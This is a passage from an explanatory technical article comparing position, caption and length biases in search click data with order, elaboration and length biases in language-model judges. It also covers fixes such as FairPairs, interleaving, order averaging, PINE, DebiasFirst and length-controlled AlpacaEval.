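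Another result in the same paper seems to bear on whether the judge "read" both answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts which answer people preferred from a model's internal activations. On a section of the LLMBar benchmark where the answer that looks better is actually worse, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with people 45.6% of the time, which is below chance, while the probe agreed 84.6% of the time. The probe had partly learned to choose the shorter answer, but after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, it still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

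So the activations contained information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect. The 45.6% is an average over both orders, which largely cancels order bias, and the bias that remains has more to do with length and polish. The result therefore doesn't show that the judges processed both answers properly and that order then biased their verdicts. On JudgeBench, where length gives no clue to the right answer, the probe did about as well as the averaged verdicts (54.8% against 54.5%).

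The probe also used activations from both orders. If a judge took in only the first answer, its activations would reflect the quality of A in one order and of B in the other. A probe with both sets of activations could then compare the two answers even though the judge never had. The probe's success therefore doesn't prove that the judge took in both answers in a single reading.

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that information is present in the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to reach its verdict. They have evidence for the first two and say that the third remains open.

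### Does trust fit better?

Trust bias, the other main explanation for position bias in search, affects clicks even on results the user has examined. This is closer to what judges seem to do, because the order-effect model also assumes that the judge considers both answers and that position biases the comparison.

Rank and order also have their largest effects in similar cases. In Agarwal and colleagues' study of email and file searches, people's trust in the ranking mainly added clicks on irrelevant results, which gave them little other reason to click. Order likewise affects a judge most when the answers give it little reason to prefer one over the other.

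Users' reason for favoring the first result is harder to apply to language-model judges. Users trust a search engine because it usually puts the best result first, but nobody has ranked the two answers in a judge's prompt, and Wang and colleagues told their judges to ignore the order. A model might have learned to expect the most important item first, because lists in its training text often start that way. But that would only explain a preference for the first answer, and it would be odd for such an expectation to reverse between news summaries and chatbot answers, or when someone changes the names "Assistant A" and "Assistant B".

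A researcher could easily test for trust in this sense by giving a judge the same pairs with three different notes: that a ranking system put the better answer first, that it put the better answer last, or that the order is random. If the judge's preference changes to match the note, it treats position as evidence. If its preference stays the same whichever note it gets, the mathematical model of trust bias may still fit its choices, but the psychological explanation doesn't.

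### An experiment that would decide

Separating skipping from an order-effect term requires pairs of answers that differ in quality, and a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge's verdicts. One way to get both is to plant errors in copies of correct answers. Pairing an original with a slightly reworded, error-free copy gives two answers of equal quality, and copies with one, two or four errors give progressively wider gaps. The judge compares every pair in both orders, and the researcher plots the change in win rate between orders against the number of planted errors.

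If the judge sometimes skips the second answer, the line is flat, and even an answer full of errors keeps winning a fixed share of comparisons when it comes first. Under the order-effect model, the line falls towards zero. With 200 pairs at a gap of 3, each judged once in each order, the random error in the change would be about three percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a change of 20 points from one of 4.

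For open-weight models, researchers can read the probability of each verdict and run the same test on the log-odds. Under the order-effect model, half the difference between A's log-odds when it is shown first and when it is shown second should be the same for every pair (0.405 in the earlier example). Under skipping, this value would rise from 0.405 for equal answers to about 1.03 at a gap of 3.

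Even with a falling line, the judge might be settling for a good-enough first answer. A researcher could test this by planting the same number of errors in both answers, so that they get worse but stay equal in quality. If order matters less as the answers get worse, the judge is behaving like a user in the cascade model. If the effect stays the same size, or favours the second answer throughout, examination doesn't explain that judge's order effect.

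## How do the fixes for order compare?

A search engine can't run a swap test on a user, so search researchers spread different orders across many users or merge two rankings into one page. Developers who use language-model judges can run the test, and they mostly make extra calls to the judge to deal with order effects. They can also edit or retrain the judge.

### Swapping neighbouring results

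Inverse propensity scoring takes the clicks as they come and reweights them afterwards. Radlinski and Joachims (2006), in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, instead changed the results page slightly so that position would cancel out. Their method, FairPairs, works like this:

1. The engine tosses a coin to decide how to pair up neighbours, either as ranks 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, or as ranks 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on.
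2. It swaps each pair with a probability of 50%.
3. If the user clicks the lower result in a pair, the log records a vote for that result over the one above it.

Suppose result D appears just below result E in 1,000 searches and gets 80 clicks, while E appears just below D in another 1,000 and gets 50. D is probably more relevant, because both counts come from the lower position and so both results had the same disadvantage.

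The proof starts from an imagined pair in which both results are only as relevant as E, the worse one. Replacing the lower result with D raises the lower result's chance of a click by some amount x. Replacing the upper result with D instead changes the lower result's chance by some amount y. D's click rate below E therefore exceeds E's click rate below D by x − y, so D wins the vote whenever x is larger than y. The method's main assumption is that x is larger. It also assumes that replacing a page with an equally relevant one wouldn't change the clicks, which fails if people skip pages they already know.

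Radlinski and Joachims tested FairPairs for about three months on a search engine for academic articles, with 44,399 queries. They had no relevance ratings, so they also swapped one of the top eight results with the 50th, which they expected to be worse. In the lower place of a pair, the 50th result drew fewer clicks than the original top results did. A poor result in the upper place also made people slightly less likely to click the one below, perhaps because they gave up. This second effect was much smaller, so the assumption that a result's clicks depend more on its own relevance than on its neighbour's held.

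No result moves more than one rank, and on average half don't move at all. The top two trade places in a quarter of searches, which still harms search quality, since swaps at those ranks measurably worsened Google's email search. The votes show which of two results is better but not by how much. Many pairs of pages may rarely or never appear next to each other, so Radlinski and Joachims suggested occasionally inserting random documents into the results to collect enough data.

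### Merging two rankings

FairPairs collects training data, whereas interleaving tests which of two ranking systems is better. The usual way to test this is an A/B test, which shows one ranking to some users and the other ranking to the rest. If the new ranking is worse, the users assigned to it keep seeing it until the test ends, as *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) points out. An A/B test at Airbnb takes weeks, because people travel only about twice a year and may search for days before they book.

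*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes Airbnb's version of interleaving. The search engine runs both rankings for the same search and randomly picks which goes first. It then takes the next unused listing from each. If the listings differ, both go on the page in that order, and the log records which ranking supplied each one. If they are the same, the listing goes on the page once and neither ranking gets credit.

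Suppose the old ranking is a, b, c, d, e, the new one is b, c, a, f, g, and the old one goes first. The first pair is a and b. Both rankings have c as their next unused listing, so it goes in without credit to either. The next pair is d and f, which makes the page a, b, c, d, f. If the user books f, the new ranking wins. Each ranking goes first half the time, so position bias cancels across users.

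With interleaving, Airbnb needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an A/B test with similar power. When engineers tested a deliberately bad ranking that moved a random listing to the top, interleaving detected the harm from one day's data on a fraction of the traffic, while the A/B test took weeks. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports a similar gain, a factor of 60, over ten experiments.

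The faster test, which merges two rankings into one list, doesn't always agree with the slower A/B test. Over 29 pairs of experiments at Airbnb, the two tests agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.6. One disagreement came from a ranking that gave up some booking probability for a second goal. Bookings didn't change in the A/B test, but the ranking lost in the merged list because its listings appeared next to more attractive ones from the old ranking. Merging can therefore misjudge a ranking whose value depends on the whole list.

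Interleaving also doesn't directly measure how much better one ranking is than another. *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) proves that the average result of team-draft interleaving, which includes Airbnb's method, doesn't equal the difference in click rates between the two rankings.

To avoid merging two rankings, Zhang and colleagues also ran both for each search, showed users only one, and checked where the booked listing would have ranked in the other. The method was up to 100 times as sensitive as an A/B test and agreed with A/B results about as well as interleaving did. Like interleaving, it requires running every search twice, which takes more computing time, but users see an ordinary ranking.

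### Asking the judge twice

For a judge, the simplest fix is to run each comparison in both orders and call a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of calls and loses information. In the 2026 audit, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38% of JudgeBench pairs, all of which would become ties. A judge that always picks the first answer would produce only ties, which are useless but favour neither answer.

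Many of those pairs still contain evidence about which answer is better. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The verdicts conflict, but A's average is 65%, so A wins. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, combining the probabilities before choosing a winner was more accurate than combining the two verdicts. Accuracy rose from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer, and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench, with a tie counted as half a correct answer.

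Those are large gains for no extra calls, but they come from a small judge whose verdicts often conflict. Picking a winner on every doubtful pair also made the judge overconfident and raised its mean squared error on RewardBench from 0.240 to 0.265. Keeping the averaged preference as a number instead of rounding it to a win lowered the error to 0.222.

### Winners and margins

Averaging keeps the right winner if the judge follows the order-effect model, with its constant shift b. If A's score is higher than B's by d, A's average chance of winning is:

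[σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)] / 2

Since σ(d − b) = 1 − σ(b − d), this average equals ½ + ½[σ(b + d) − σ(b − d)]. The difference in brackets is positive exactly when d is positive, so the better answer stays ahead however strong the order effect is.

Averaging the two orders preserves the margin less well. Take three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a judge with b = 2, which picks the first of two equal answers 88% of the time. After averaging, each one-point gap shrinks to 0.45 and the two-point gap to 1.05. In a Bradley-Terry model, gaps must add up, but 0.45 plus 0.45 is only 0.90, so no three scores can reproduce all the averaged results. Cai and colleagues make the broader point that when b isn't zero, a single list of Bradley-Terry scores generally can't represent order-averaged probabilities.

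The distortion is smaller for a judge with b = 0.5. The one-point gap looks like 0.94 and the two-point gap like 1.91, so the scores nearly add up. Even the distortion at b = 2 may be harmless for a leaderboard that reports only the order of the models, although it can matter when different models face different opponents. It is more likely to affect a reward model, which learns from the size of the gaps.

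If the judge reports probabilities, averaging the log-odds instead avoids the problem. The two orders give d + b and d − b, which average to d. This works even if b differs from pair to pair, provided it has the same size in both orders. It fails when the judge reports a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, because the log-odds are then infinite.

Another option, usually called calibration, is to estimate b and remove it. Cai and colleagues fit one b per judge together with the answers' scores. This also lets them use data where some answers came first more often than others, provided the mix of comparisons allows b to be estimated. A developer could save calls by estimating b on a sample and running the remaining comparisons in one order. But an estimate from one task may be badly wrong for another, as the conflicting results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest.

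Swapping the order can't remove an effect that depends on both the order and the answer. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A is more polished. When the judge reads A first, it settles for A 40% of the time. When it reads B first, it settles for B only 10% of the time. Otherwise it weighs both fairly and picks each half the time. A then wins 70% of comparisons when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, so it averages 57.5% even though both orders are used equally often.

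### More than two orders

Two answers can be ordered in two ways, five in 120, and 20 in about 2.4 billion billion. Averaging over every order quickly becomes impossible, so developers average over a few.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested how many orders of a rubric's score options a judge needs to see. Judges scored each answer ten times, using ten balanced orders, ten random orders, or the usual order every time. Scores from balanced orders correlated better with human ratings than scores from the usual order in 8 of 12 comparisons, by up to 0.083, and were never detectably worse. The improvement was mainly in the judges with the strongest bias. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%.

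Some of that gain may have nothing to do with order bias. By default, the judges ran at their least random setting, where repeating one prompt ten times adds little, while using ten different prompts also averages out errors unrelated to order.

For whole rankings, permutation self-consistency (PermSC) has the model sort several shuffled copies of a list, then picks the ranking closest to all the results. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benefit of PermSC peaked at six to eight copies, which requires six to eight times the computation for every search.

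### Editing the attention

A developer who can change a model's internal calculations can make order irrelevant in a single run. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced position bias to two parts of a transformer, causal masking and position encoding. Causal masking lets the second answer draw on the first but not the reverse. Position encoding represents how far apart two tokens are. In their experiments, causal masking generally favoured distant text, while the most common position encoding favoured nearby text.

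Their method, PINE, changes both and needs no retraining:

1. Each answer can draw on the other. Within an answer, tokens still see only earlier tokens, because word order matters there.
2. When an answer's tokens collect information, the model treats that answer as the last one in the prompt.
3. The model measures how much attention each answer would get without any position information, averaged over the answer's length.
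4. It assigns positions according to those scores, with the most important answer closest to the tokens that are collecting information.

PINE applies these steps in every layer and attention head, including for the tokens that produce the verdict. None of the steps uses the original order, so swapping the answers can't change the output. Wang and colleagues prove this by following the calculation through the layers. PINE raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs by 8 to 10 percentage points, and Llama 3 70B with PINE did better than two 2024 versions of GPT-4.

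The method requires access to the model's weights and adds computation for sorting the answers, though far less than running every order. Its proof covers answers whose text stays the same when they move. If the prompt labels whichever answer comes first "Assistant A", moving an answer changes its label, and a bias toward one label can remain.

Wang and colleagues found that an early version of PINE, which added up attention scores without dividing by length, turned position bias into length bias. That version would still have scored perfectly on a swap test. The final version still favours whichever answer already attracts more attention, because it places that answer nearer and the position encoding favours nearby text. Placing that answer farther away worked less well in their tests.

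### Training the judge

Retraining takes extra work once instead of at every comparison. The simplest approach is to shuffle the items in the training examples while keeping the correct answer the same, so that position no longer helps predict it. Shuffling works well, but RankZephyr, a language model trained on shuffled lists to sort search results, still does worse when the relevant passage comes late in its input.

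A developer can also reward a judge during training for giving the same verdict in both orders. This reward is risky on its own, because a judge that always picks the longer answer, or always calls a tie, earns it in full. It therefore needs to be combined with a reward for accuracy, which requires trusted labels.

### Propensities for a language model

DebiasFirst, Qiao and colleagues' method, takes inverse propensity scoring directly from search and uses it to train a language model. The model reads a query and 20 passages and sorts the passages by relevance. It was trained on 40,000 lists that GPT-4 had ordered.

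To estimate the propensities, Qiao and colleagues took 3,000 queries, found 20 passages for each with a keyword search, and shuffled each list ten times. They then used FIRST, an existing sorting model, to sort the 30,000 shuffled lists. The propensity ω for input place i and output rank j is the share of all passages that started at i and ended at j. With 20 places and 20 ranks there are 400 combinations, so each would have a propensity of 1/400 if input order didn't affect the model. If FIRST moves passages from the last place to the top rank half that often, the propensity for that combination is 1/800.

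The training loss compares pairs of passages. If passage u should rank above passage v, and the model gives them scores s_u and s_v, then:

loss = sum over pairs of w × log(1 + e^(s_v − s_u)) / (ω_u × ω_v)

Here w gives more weight to passages near the top of the ranking, and ω_u is the propensity for moving from u's input place to its correct rank. The logarithm is large when the model scores the wrong passage higher. Dividing by the propensities gives mistakes more weight when the correct move is one that FIRST rarely makes. The full objective adds a tenth of this loss to the ordinary loss for writing out the correct order.

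Qiao and colleagues also rotated the training lists so that each passage appears at several evenly spaced positions. They measured performance with NDCG@10, a score for the top ten results that gives more credit for relevant results higher up, with a maximum of 100. The table shows averages over ten data sets. "Original order" is the order in which a first search engine returned the passages.

| Training method | Original order | Shuffled order |
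|---|---|---|
| No shuffling | 50.2 | 40.3 |
| Random shuffling | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Random shuffling and propensity weights | 52.5 | 51.9 |
| Balanced rotation | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| Balanced rotation and propensity weights (DebiasFirst) | 52.4 | 52.0 |

Most of the improvement on shuffled lists comes from shuffling the training data. On those lists, propensity weights add 2.1 points to random shuffling but only 0.1 to balanced rotation. A developer who can balance the training lists therefore gets nearly all the robustness without estimating propensities, although the weights still add half a point on lists in the original order.

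In a single run, DebiasFirst also beat averaging over orders (FIRST combined with PermSC) on all 20 shuffles of one test set and on 17 of 20 shuffles of another.

Qiao and colleagues moved the relevant passage through all 20 positions and found that DebiasFirst scored about the same in each, while the other models scored lower towards the end. But RankZephyr beat DebiasFirst when the passage was in the first three positions, and FIRST and ListT5 beat it in the first four. Search engines are designed to put relevant passages first, so a model that favours the top of its input is often right. On MS MARCO, the source of the training queries, DebiasFirst scored 43.7 with the passages in their original order, against 44.3 for FIRST. When two chatbot answers are shown in random order, position carries no such information, so a judge loses no accuracy by ignoring it.

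"Propensity" means something different in DebiasFirst than it does for clicks. For clicks, it is the chance that a user looked at a result, and dividing by it makes up for missing observations. DebiasFirst has no missing observations, because GPT-4 ranked the passages in every training list and the model sees all of them. Its propensity is how often an older model makes a certain move, and dividing by it gives more weight in training to the moves that the older model rarely made. That may be a sensible way to train, but the proof for clicks doesn't apply to it.

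Inverse propensity scoring and DebiasFirst also target different biases. Clicks are biased labels, which inverse propensity scoring corrects before the ranking system learns from them. DebiasFirst uses GPT-4's rankings as correct labels and is meant to keep the new model from developing its own bias. If GPT-4 favoured the passages it read first, the labels already contain that preference, and the weights don't remove it.

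## How do appearance and length sway users and judges?

Showing two answers in both orders balances their positions but doesn't change their length or layout. Moving a search result up or down likewise leaves its title and snippet unchanged. To measure the effect of appearance, researchers need two items that look different but are equally good.

### What makes people click

Search engines describe each result with a caption, made up of a title, a snippet and the page's address. In *The Influence of Caption Features on Clickthrough Patterns in Web Search*, Clarke, Agichtein and colleagues (2007) used the logs of Microsoft's Windows Live search engine to study which captions attract clicks. Because higher results get more clicks anyway, the researchers looked for neighbouring results where the lower one got more clicks, which they called clickthrough inversions. In these pairs, something about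 the lower result must have outweighed its worse position.

Relevance clearly doesn't explain all of these inversions. Assessors had rated both pages in 355 of them, based on the pages themselves rather than the captions. The lower page was more relevant in 33.5% of these cases, the two were equal in 37.7%, and the upper page was more relevant in 28.7%. The ratings used a six-point scale, so some pairs rated equal may have differed slightly.

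Clarke and colleagues then collected nearly 5,000 inversions and a comparison set of ordinary pairs, in which the upper result got more clicks. They matched the two sets as closely as they could on rank and number of clicks. If a feature attracts clicks, the lower result should have it more often among the inversions than among the ordinary pairs. The table shows how often the lower result had the advantage on each feature, counting only pairs whose results differed on it.

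| Advantage of the lower result | Inversions | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Address is the query itself (www.query.com) | 59.5% | 33.5% |
| Title or snippet includes "official" | 60.2% | 38.2% |
| Snippet is more readable | 54.7% | 39.2% |
| Address has fewer slashes | 55.2% | 43.9% |
| Title contains more of the query's words | 58.8% | 48.5% |
| Has a snippet when the other result doesn't | 60.4% | 51.9% |

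The evidence on readability and missing snippets is the weakest. Differences that large would arise by chance about one time in 25, and Clarke and colleagues tested fifteen features, which makes a chance finding more likely. However, both features had also passed a pilot test. Clarke and colleagues were surprised to find that the words "encyclopedia" and "Wikipedia" were associated with fewer clicks.

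These are correlations, and many of the clicks may have been sensible. Someone who types "craigslist" wants www.craigslist.org, so a matching address is good evidence that the page is the right one. Clarke and colleagues didn't match the two sets on relevance, so the table mixes useful clues with superficial appeal.

An experiment can separate the effect of a result's appearance from that of its relevance by changing only the appearance. Yue, Patel and Roehrig did this with bold type at Google. Search engines often bold the query's words, so a title that repeats the query stands out. Such a title is also more likely to belong to a relevant page, so a count of clicks alone can't show how much the bold type contributed. *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010), a blog post about the work, explains that the researchers used A/B tests to measure how bolding words in titles and snippets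 changed click rates. Yue and colleagues found that attractive titles drew extra clicks. Bold type can't make a page more relevant, so a search engine that learned from those clicks would overrate the pages that got them.

Captions can also draw clicks by alarming people. *Captions and Biases in Diagnostic Search*, a study of searches about medical concerns, found that accounting for potentially alarming content in captions significantly improved a model's click predictions. The study suggests giving such clicks less weight when training a ranking system.

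### Separating the snippet from the page

The dynamic Bayesian network model separates the attractiveness of a result (a) from the satisfaction of people who open the page (s). Chapelle and Zhang multiply them to get the chance that someone who looks at the result ends up satisfied:

relevance = a × s

If users always keep going until they are satisfied, estimating both numbers takes little more than counting. Users must have looked at everything down to their last click, and the last click must have satisfied them. So, leaving out a small adjustment for scarce data:

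a = clicks on the result / times it appeared at or above the last click

s = times it was the last click / clicks on the result

Suppose two results each appeared at or above the last click in 1,000 searches. The first got 600 clicks and was the last click 180 times, so a is 0.6, s is 0.3 and its relevance is 0.18. The other got 400 clicks and was the last click 280 times, so a is 0.4, s is 0.7 and its relevance is 0.28. Sorting by relevance puts the second result, which is the better page, above the first, which got more clicks because its snippet was catchier.

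The product of attractiveness and satisfaction still depends on the snippet, though. A page with an attractiveness of 0.2 and a satisfaction of 0.9 gets 0.18, the same as the catchy result, even though it satisfies nearly everyone who opens it. Ranking by satisfaction alone wouldn't fully solve this, because the few people who click on a dull snippet may have a special reason to want that page.

The last click is also an unreliable sign of satisfaction, because some users stop clicking when they give up. Satisfaction became more useful once Chapelle and Zhang's model included clicks on the "next" button, and leaving satisfaction out then lowered ranking quality by a statistically significant 1.2%.

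### The first reports of length bias

Early tests of LLM judges used answers that had been made longer but not better. In their 2023 paper on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding any information, then put the reworded list in front of the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two.

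Later that year, Saito and colleagues found in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that GPT-4 favoured longer answers more than people did. GPT-4 could therefore detect crude repetition and still overrate ordinary long answers.

### Elaboration, markdown and filler

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, tested different kinds of padding separately. They built answers out of short factual statements, which let them change the wording without changing the facts. The terse version listed the statements, and the elaborated version added a clause to each one that sounded authoritative but had no content.

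As a judge, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer in every pair. It also chose answers formatted in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type, over plain ones in every pair. But it penalized answers padded with obvious filler. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge rewards apparent substance rather than length itself.

A score of 100% doesn't show how strong the preference is. The two answers had the same content, and in the main tests Xu and colleagues had judges reply with only "A" or "B". Because the judges couldn't call a tie, even a slight preference could decide every pair.

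A better measure of strength is whether elaboration can make up for errors. Xu and colleagues wrote sets of 30 answers about the Moon. Each answer contained six statements drawn from 12 true and 12 false ones. Five answers in each set had no errors, and elaborated answers were no more accurate than terse ones. The judge compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers ranked the answers with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

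On average, only half of the error-free answers made the top five with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, and 56% did with GPT-4o-mini. Most of Llama's mistakes came from its preference for elaboration rather than a lack of factual knowledge, since a model that accounted for elaboration raised its figure to 82%. Collecting more comparisons didn't help, because the rankings settled on the wrong answers. Presenting each pair in both orders and taking the majority verdict didn't help either. Among the five competent judges with the strongest preference for elaboration, that method placed 61% of the error-free answers in the top five, the same as an ordinary win count.

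### Longer answers in ordinary comparisons

The 2026 audit of 21 judges by Norman and colleagues seems to show almost no length bias. They measured the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict on MT-Bench, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect one. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Length correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0103 |
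| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.0084 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0067 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0034 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0032 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0018 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0011 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.0004 |

The top of the table shows the audit's three highest figures, and the figures for the other 18 judges were all below 0.005. Norman and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023, but they warn that they used only one prompt and one measure.

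The audit's correlations look too small to be right. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs, so chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction, and the largest correlation in the audit is half that.

Length is also a fair predictor of what people prefer on MT-Bench, with a score of 0.62 in Mukherjee and Sitaram, where guessing would score about 0.5. Suppose a rule based on length picks the human favourite 62% of the time, and a judge agrees with people on 85% of pairs, with errors unrelated to length. The judge will then agree with the rule about 58% of the time, which is a correlation with length of roughly 0.17 if each answer counts only as longer or shorter. A judge with no length bias should therefore have a far higher correlation than any in the audit.

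The near-zero figures may come from the calculation. For instance, if it combined both answer orders without reversing the length difference, the two verdicts of a judge that chose the same answer each time would cancel out. That is only a guess, but the audit is weak evidence that length bias has gone away.

Even a correctly calculated correlation wouldn't measure bias on its own, because it doesn't account for how often the longer answer is better. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge 419 human-labelled pairs from LLMBar. On the Natural subset, the judge preferred the longer answer 55% of the time, and the longer answer was labelled better 56% of the time. On Neighbor, a subset designed to make the worse answer look attractive, the judge preferred the longer answer 40% of the time, but it was labelled better only 13% of the time.

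As a judge, GPT-4o-mini seems to favor long answers on Natural and short ones on Neighbor if we look only at its choices. When those choices are compared with the labels, it has no length bias on Natural and a large one on Neighbor. It agreed with the labels 94% of the time on Natural and 58% of the time on Neighbor.

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open-weight judges on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, and 72% did worse than chance. Always picking the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. On the easy pairs, the median judge scored 89%. Averaging over both answer orders lowered the judges' accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 48.3% to 45.6%, because position bias had partly hidden length bias. The benchmark's designers built these pairs to fool judges, so the results show that appearance can mislead a judge but don't show how often it does so in everyday use.

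### Are stronger judges less biased?

Xu and colleagues estimated for each of 15 judges how much elaboration added to an answer's log-odds of winning. This table shows ten of those judges. The last column is the share of error-free answers that reached the top five under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

| Judge | Effect of elaboration (log-odds) | Sets of answers | Error-free answers in the top five |
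|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.78 | 10 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +1.32 | 3 | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.98 | 5 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 | 3 | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.38 | 3 | 100% |
| Phi-4 | +0.34 | 10 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.22 | 1 | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 | 3 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | 1 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 3 | 93% |

The estimates are useful for comparing judges but not as absolute measures. An effect of 0.98 implies that GPT-4o-mini would choose an elaborated answer over an equally good one 73% of the time, but in the direct test it chose the elaborated answer every time. The comparisons alone can't determine the effect's size, so the estimates also depend on assumptions made in the fitting.

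The stronger judges tend to have smaller effects, which fits the gap between GPT-4 and the other judges in the 2023 repeated-list test. But Phi-4, which the researchers ran on a single graphics card, had a smaller effect than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred terse answers. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the weakest judge, preferred them even more strongly (−0.98).

The evidence on the strongest judges is also limited. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged only one set of answers, and all the sets in the table were about the Moon. A judge that can spot every false statement about the Moon doesn't need to rely on appearance, so it might do worse on a subject it knows less well.

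### Choosing before and after reading

A search user has to choose a result before reading the page, so it makes sense to go by the caption. A judge has the whole answer in its prompt and should need such clues less, but it may lack the knowledge to check what the answer says. It may then treat a confident, detailed explanation as a sign that a statement is true, much as a user may take the word "official" as a sign that a page is reliable. This would explain why the preference for elaboration is mostly weaker in judges that have that knowledge.

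A researcher could test this by telling the judge which statements are true. If the judge then stops preferring elaborate answers with errors to terse answers without them, it had been using elaboration as a clue to accuracy. If the preference persists, the judge rewards elaboration even when it has been told that the answer contains errors.

Attractiveness is harder to separate from satisfaction when the judge is a language model. A click model can estimate both because the log records what users do after they open a page, such as going back to click another result. A judge's verdict is not followed by any such behavior that would show whether the winning answer was as good as it looked. For some tasks, a developer can test the answer, for example by running its code or checking a calculation against the known result. For most open-ended questions, the closest substitute is to ask people,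 who may also like long and tidy answers.

The search experiments carry over to language-model judges better for formatting than for length. A search engine can change the bold type in a caption without changing the page, and a researcher can put the same words in markdown or plain text. But cutting a long answer may remove something useful. Xu and colleagues found that people gave longer summaries higher scores on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, so a judge that prefers longer summaries is partly right. Longer answers also tended to rank higher on Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt. This is weaker evidence that the longer answers were better, because GPT-4 may have length bias too.

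Whether a preference for formatting counts as a bias depends on what the judge is asked to assess. In the Moon test, the judge was asked which answer was "more accurate and complete", and bullet points don't make an answer more accurate or complete. If the judge had been asked which answer was easier to read, a preference for bullet points would have been reasonable.

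## Do corrections for length remove the bias or move it?

If a judge or reward model overrates long answers, the obvious fix is to estimate how much length adds to the score and subtract it. This correction is fairly safe on a leaderboard, where the answers already exist. It is riskier in training, because the language model will then write new answers that suit the corrected score.

### Win rates at equal length

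In the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo acts as judge and compares a tested model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. For each instruction, it gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average is that model's win rate. AlpacaEval randomizes the order of the answers, but its original version did not adjust for length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%.

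Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of a win = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction term

The model term measures how good the new model is compared with the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The coefficient φ measures how much length matters. The function tanh levels off at 1, so each extra sentence counts for less than the one before. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and average the predicted win probabilities to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

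Here is an invented example that leaves out the instruction term. A new model's answers are 200 characters longer than the baseline's on half the instructions, where it wins 55% of the time. They are 1,000 characters longer on the other half, where it wins 65%. Its raw win rate is 60%. The standard deviation of the length differences is 400, so the scaled differences are 0.5 and 2.5, and tanh turns these into 0.462 and 0.987. The win rates have log-odds of 0.201 and 0.619, so:

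φ = (0.619 − 0.201) / (0.987 − 0.462) = 0.80

model term = 0.201 − 0.80 × 0.462 = −0.17

Log-odds of −0.17 correspond to a win rate of about 46%, so the model now loses to the baseline. But the model never wrote an answer as short as the baseline's, so the 46% is an extrapolation. The calculation also assumes that the extra wins came from length. If the model gave its longest answers where it had the most to say, the regression has removed some credit it deserved.

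The table shows how much instructions to be concise or verbose changed three models' win rates.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
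| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

Even after the correction for length, Claude 2.1 gained five points when it was asked for detail. The regression may have missed some of the bias, or the detailed answers may have been better.

Across 38 models, correcting for length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, a gain that falls just short of statistical significance. Arena voters may also like long answers, so the closer match suggests that length influenced the judge's choices more than it influenced the voters', but not that length should have no influence at all.

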